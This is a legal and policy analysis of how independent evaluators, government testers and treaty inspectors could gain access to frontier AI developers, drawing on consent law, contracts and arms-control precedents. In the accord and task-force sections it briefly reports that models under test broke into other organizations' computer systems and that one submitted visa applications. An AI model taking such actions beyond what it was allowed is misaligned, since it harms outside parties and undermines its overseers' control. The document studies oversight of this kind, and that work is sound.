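Under the October draft, evaluators who found an imminent danger would have had 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The draft would also have let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that a developer can replace next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is guaranteed. Nuclear plants and national banks also pay for their own supervision, but they pay fees to a government agency, which chooses the inspectors.

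In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticized Amodei for comparing Anthropic's voluntary monitoring by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to bank supervision. He argued that bank regulators are effective because they are backed by serious government penalties. This objection to voluntary monitoring is sound, but the November plan would address much of it by making access compulsory and letting the government block models. Congress would still have to set the penalties.

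Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a federal law. But Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia quoted by Stanton, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that passes.

### If the resident worked for an international body

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed up to 30 Soviet inspectors at a time to live beside and monitor a private American factory, the Hercules rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Americans did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and the arrangement lasted until 2001. The inspectors watched the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no general right to walk around inside the factories.

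An international inspector stationed at a data center could carry out the same boundary checks used for classified rooms, but would also need usage records or a trusted computer to learn what the chips were computing. Inspectors are much less likely to get the full access an employee has. A foreign inspector with that access would see controlled technology every day, which would require an export license or an exemption, and the company would fear losing its methods to a competitor.

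The power to halt a training run would have to stay with American officials, because giving it to a foreign inspector would make Yoo's objection to inspectors without a federal appointment much stronger. The treaty could instead let a resident inspector notify the US government and the international agency at the same time, and give American officials a few hours to act. Other treaty members would then know if the United States had ignored a warning.

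An international resident inspector would be less likely to hope for a job at the company, but might be loyal to a home government that wants the company's secrets. The agency could pair residents of different nationalities and rotate them often. It could also station an American government evaluator with an international inspector. The American would have the legal right to open files and question staff, and the international inspector would choose some of the checks and confirm the results. China would have to accept the same arrangement in Hangzhou.

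## Access by agreement instead of compulsion

In October 2026 Anthropic let six staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, work inside the company, although no law required it to. A company may show its own buildings, records and models to almost anyone, subject to export controls and its duties to customers. US officials also rely on developers' agreement to test frontier models, because no statute clearly lets them require testing.

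If a company breaks a contract that promised access, the other side can sue. But American courts usually award money and seldom order a company to keep cooperating, and an evaluator who loses access has usually lost little money. The parties can agree in advance, within limits, on the sum owed for a breach, or make a government purchase conditional on access. A pledge given for nothing in return is usually not a contract. A company that drops such a pledge risks bad publicity, retaliation from officials and, if it misled the public, a lawsuit.

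### Government testing agreements

The Commerce Department's testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute and now CAISI, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the two older deals as "updated MOUs". Memorandums of understanding usually record what each side intends to do without giving either one a right to sue. Congress has not written the center's responsibilities into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. The department could therefore stop testing, or a company could stop submitting models, without breaking a statute.

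Executive Order 14409 added another voluntary arrangement in early June. According to King & Spalding, developers may submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials discussed the arrangement with the leading companies at the White House in August but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers.

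Neither arrangement appears to cover data centers or usage records. Testing a finished model can show its capabilities, but gives only a rough idea of how much computation went into training it.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It followed several incidents in which models under test had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

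- Technical controls that monitor models during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
- A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the world's AI computing power, did not sign it.

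At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also do not appear to specify what an auditor may see or who receives the findings, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to read a few policy documents.

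### What private evaluators may see and publish

Two developers have gone further than the accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Anthropic supplied METR's staff with equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

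| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access, similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
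| Termination | No public notice period or penalty | No public notice period or penalty |

Anthropic's right to redact mattered more than its lack of a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

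A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the full report, and acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### Fast and deep, but easy to end

Agreements can produce access much sooner than legislation. In September, Amodei promised to embed evaluators. METR had started by mid-October and published its assessment on November 5. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not take effect for another 18 months.

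Access by agreement can also be deeper than a warrant would allow. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models during training and speak directly to employees. An administrative warrant would have to name the records and areas in advance. A company that has freely agreed to this access also has no reason to go to court over whether its industry is closely regulated.

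When access depends on agreement, the company decides whom to invite. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports the industry's response that the research community has always been small and close-knit. That explains the ties but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The revocation criticism is harder to answer because it would apply even to an evaluator with no social ties to the company.

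Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more obvious conflict of interest. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying the firm to evaluate Anthropic's models, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

A developer that planned to break a treaty's training limit would be the least likely to agree to an inspection. Voluntary agreements give inspectors no access to such a company, or to a cloud provider that never signed one.

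### Pressure on evaluators and their sources

Outside evaluators need a developer's employees to talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

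Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Either way, an employee who reads about the case may hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to government authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients. An access agreement could add that protection by naming the subjects staff may discuss with evaluators and barring the company from punishing them for it.

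Government evaluators face political pressure. In June officials told the Commerce Department's center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president may supervise a Commerce Department agency, so this was not necessarily improper. But a company might hope for gentler findings or fear harsher ones, depending on its relations with the White House.

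### How voluntary are these agreements?

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. On June 12, days after the order creating the voluntary framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable. Officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners, and OpenAI initially did so. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, had raised safety concerns about the company with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

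Anthropic got its models back 19 days later, on July 1. Conner, in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. The episode concerned the release of models, and the export controls gave officials no new right to enter a building, but every developer learned what might happen if it refused to cooperate.

Later messages were just as harsh. The task force first acted in October, after an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its vice chairs,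 Emil Michael, is the Pentagon official who had vowed to use export controls against companies that did not cooperate. The accord is therefore voluntary in that no law requires it, but a developer would take a real risk by leaving.

### When pressure makes consent invalid

A company that lets officials inspect gives up its Fourth Amendment objection only if it consents voluntarily. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the Supreme Court told judges to consider all the circumstances when deciding whether consent was voluntary, and did not require officials to mention the right to refuse. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), police told a woman that they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The Court held that she had not consented, because an officer who claims to have a warrant in effect tells the occupant that she cannot refuse.

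Courts generally accept consent given after officials threaten to do something lawful, such as applying for a warrant they have grounds to seek. Consent would be more doubtful if officials threatened to restrict a developer's exports only to see its training records, without any genuine export concern. The developer could also cite *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not threaten companies to punish someone else's speech. This argument would be strongest if officials had singled out the developer for its public opinions.

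Even so, a developer would find it hard to prove coercion because, unlike the woman in *Bumper*, it has lawyers and time to think. Winning might also achieve little, since a judge could stop prosecutors from using the records but could not make the officials forget them. A developer that objects to a demand should therefore say so in writing before giving officials access.

### When a private auditor acts for the government

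The Fourth Amendment does not restrict an auditor who works only for the company. If the auditor hands over what it finds, officials can usually look at the same material without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), delivery company employees opened a damaged package and found white powder, and the Supreme Court allowed federal agents to examine it again.

The Fourth Amendment can apply if the auditor is acting for the government. Courts look mainly at how far officials encouraged the search and whether the searcher had reasons of its own. METR's work at Anthropic is probably private, because Anthropic invited it and METR chooses what to publish. Auditors hired under the accord are harder to classify, because officials pressed for the deadline but the companies choose the auditors and their tasks. If a statute required the audit and sent the results to a regulator, a court would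 probably treat it as a government search, as the Supreme Court treated the railroads' drug tests in *Skinner*.

Nonprofit status would not prevent this. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was a government entity or agent when it opened a user's email. Federal law had given the center special duties and powers to handle reports of child abuse images. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion.

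Whether an auditor counts as a government agent matters more to users than to the developer. A developer that freely hires an auditor has consented to a search of its own files, so it can hardly object if the auditor was acting for the government. Its users have not consented, and if officials had in effect appointed an auditor who read their conversations, they could argue after *Chatrie* that the government had searched their private papers. An agreement can reduce this risk by denying auditors access to chats that can be traced to individual users.

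### Government contracts and public promises

The government can also ask for access as a condition of a purchase. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a contractor doing experimental work for the Navy had agreed to let officials inspect its accounts. The Supreme Court held that the contractor could not object when federal agents inspected them. The Court later set the judgment aside on other grounds, but judges still cite its reasoning.

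A contract clause could reach companies that the accord misses, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. The clause could require companies to keep usage records for a year and show those records to US officials. The government could enforce it through the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly lies about meeting an important condition of payment can owe three times the government's loss. The clause would be easiest to defend if it covered only the model or machines the government was buying. A condition that opened all of a company's commercial training to inspectors would more closely resemble the bargain the Supreme Court rejected in *Frost*.

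Procurement gives the government no leverage over a company that can do without the contract. Anthropic gave up most of its classified work rather than accept the Pentagon's terms for how the Pentagon could use Claude. Congress might also limit procurement as a route to access by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act's ban on requiring contractors to waive their constitutional rights.

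Consumer law can give public promises some force. If a developer announced that an independent auditor was monitoring its models, that would be a factual claim, and the Federal Trade Commission could treat it as deceptive if the auditor had no real access. A promise to "aim" to hold a board meeting is much harder to enforce. Listed companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, also risk investor lawsuits if they mislead the market about their safety controls. But a developer can usually avoid these legal risks by openly withdrawing a promise before breaking it.

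### Could another state rely on these agreements?

China could not safely rely on any of these arrangements as they stand. The US government cannot guarantee access that a company is free to end, and the accord does not give other governments a right to see the auditors' work. Britain is a close ally, but its Parliament could not get the unredacted METR report. The information Anthropic keeps from the public includes details of computing and training, which inspectors would have to check under a treaty limit on training. China would also have little reason to trust tests by an American agency whose staff report to the White House.

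Better drafting could make it harder for developers to withdraw access. A developer could sign a contract with the US government for the length of the treaty, with a large payment due if it shut inspectors out. US contract law lets two parties give enforceable rights to a third, so the contract could allow the treaty's inspection agency to sue. The agency could ask for several months' notice before any termination, which would at least warn other countries. Congress would still need to pass a statute to cover companies that refused to sign.

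Private agreements may be more useful as trials. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American scientists were recording there within months, although the two governments had not agreed on such monitoring. A willing AI developer could host a similar trial, in which engineers from several countries could learn whether trusted computers or sealed meters work. The host can still limit its cooperation, however. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions.
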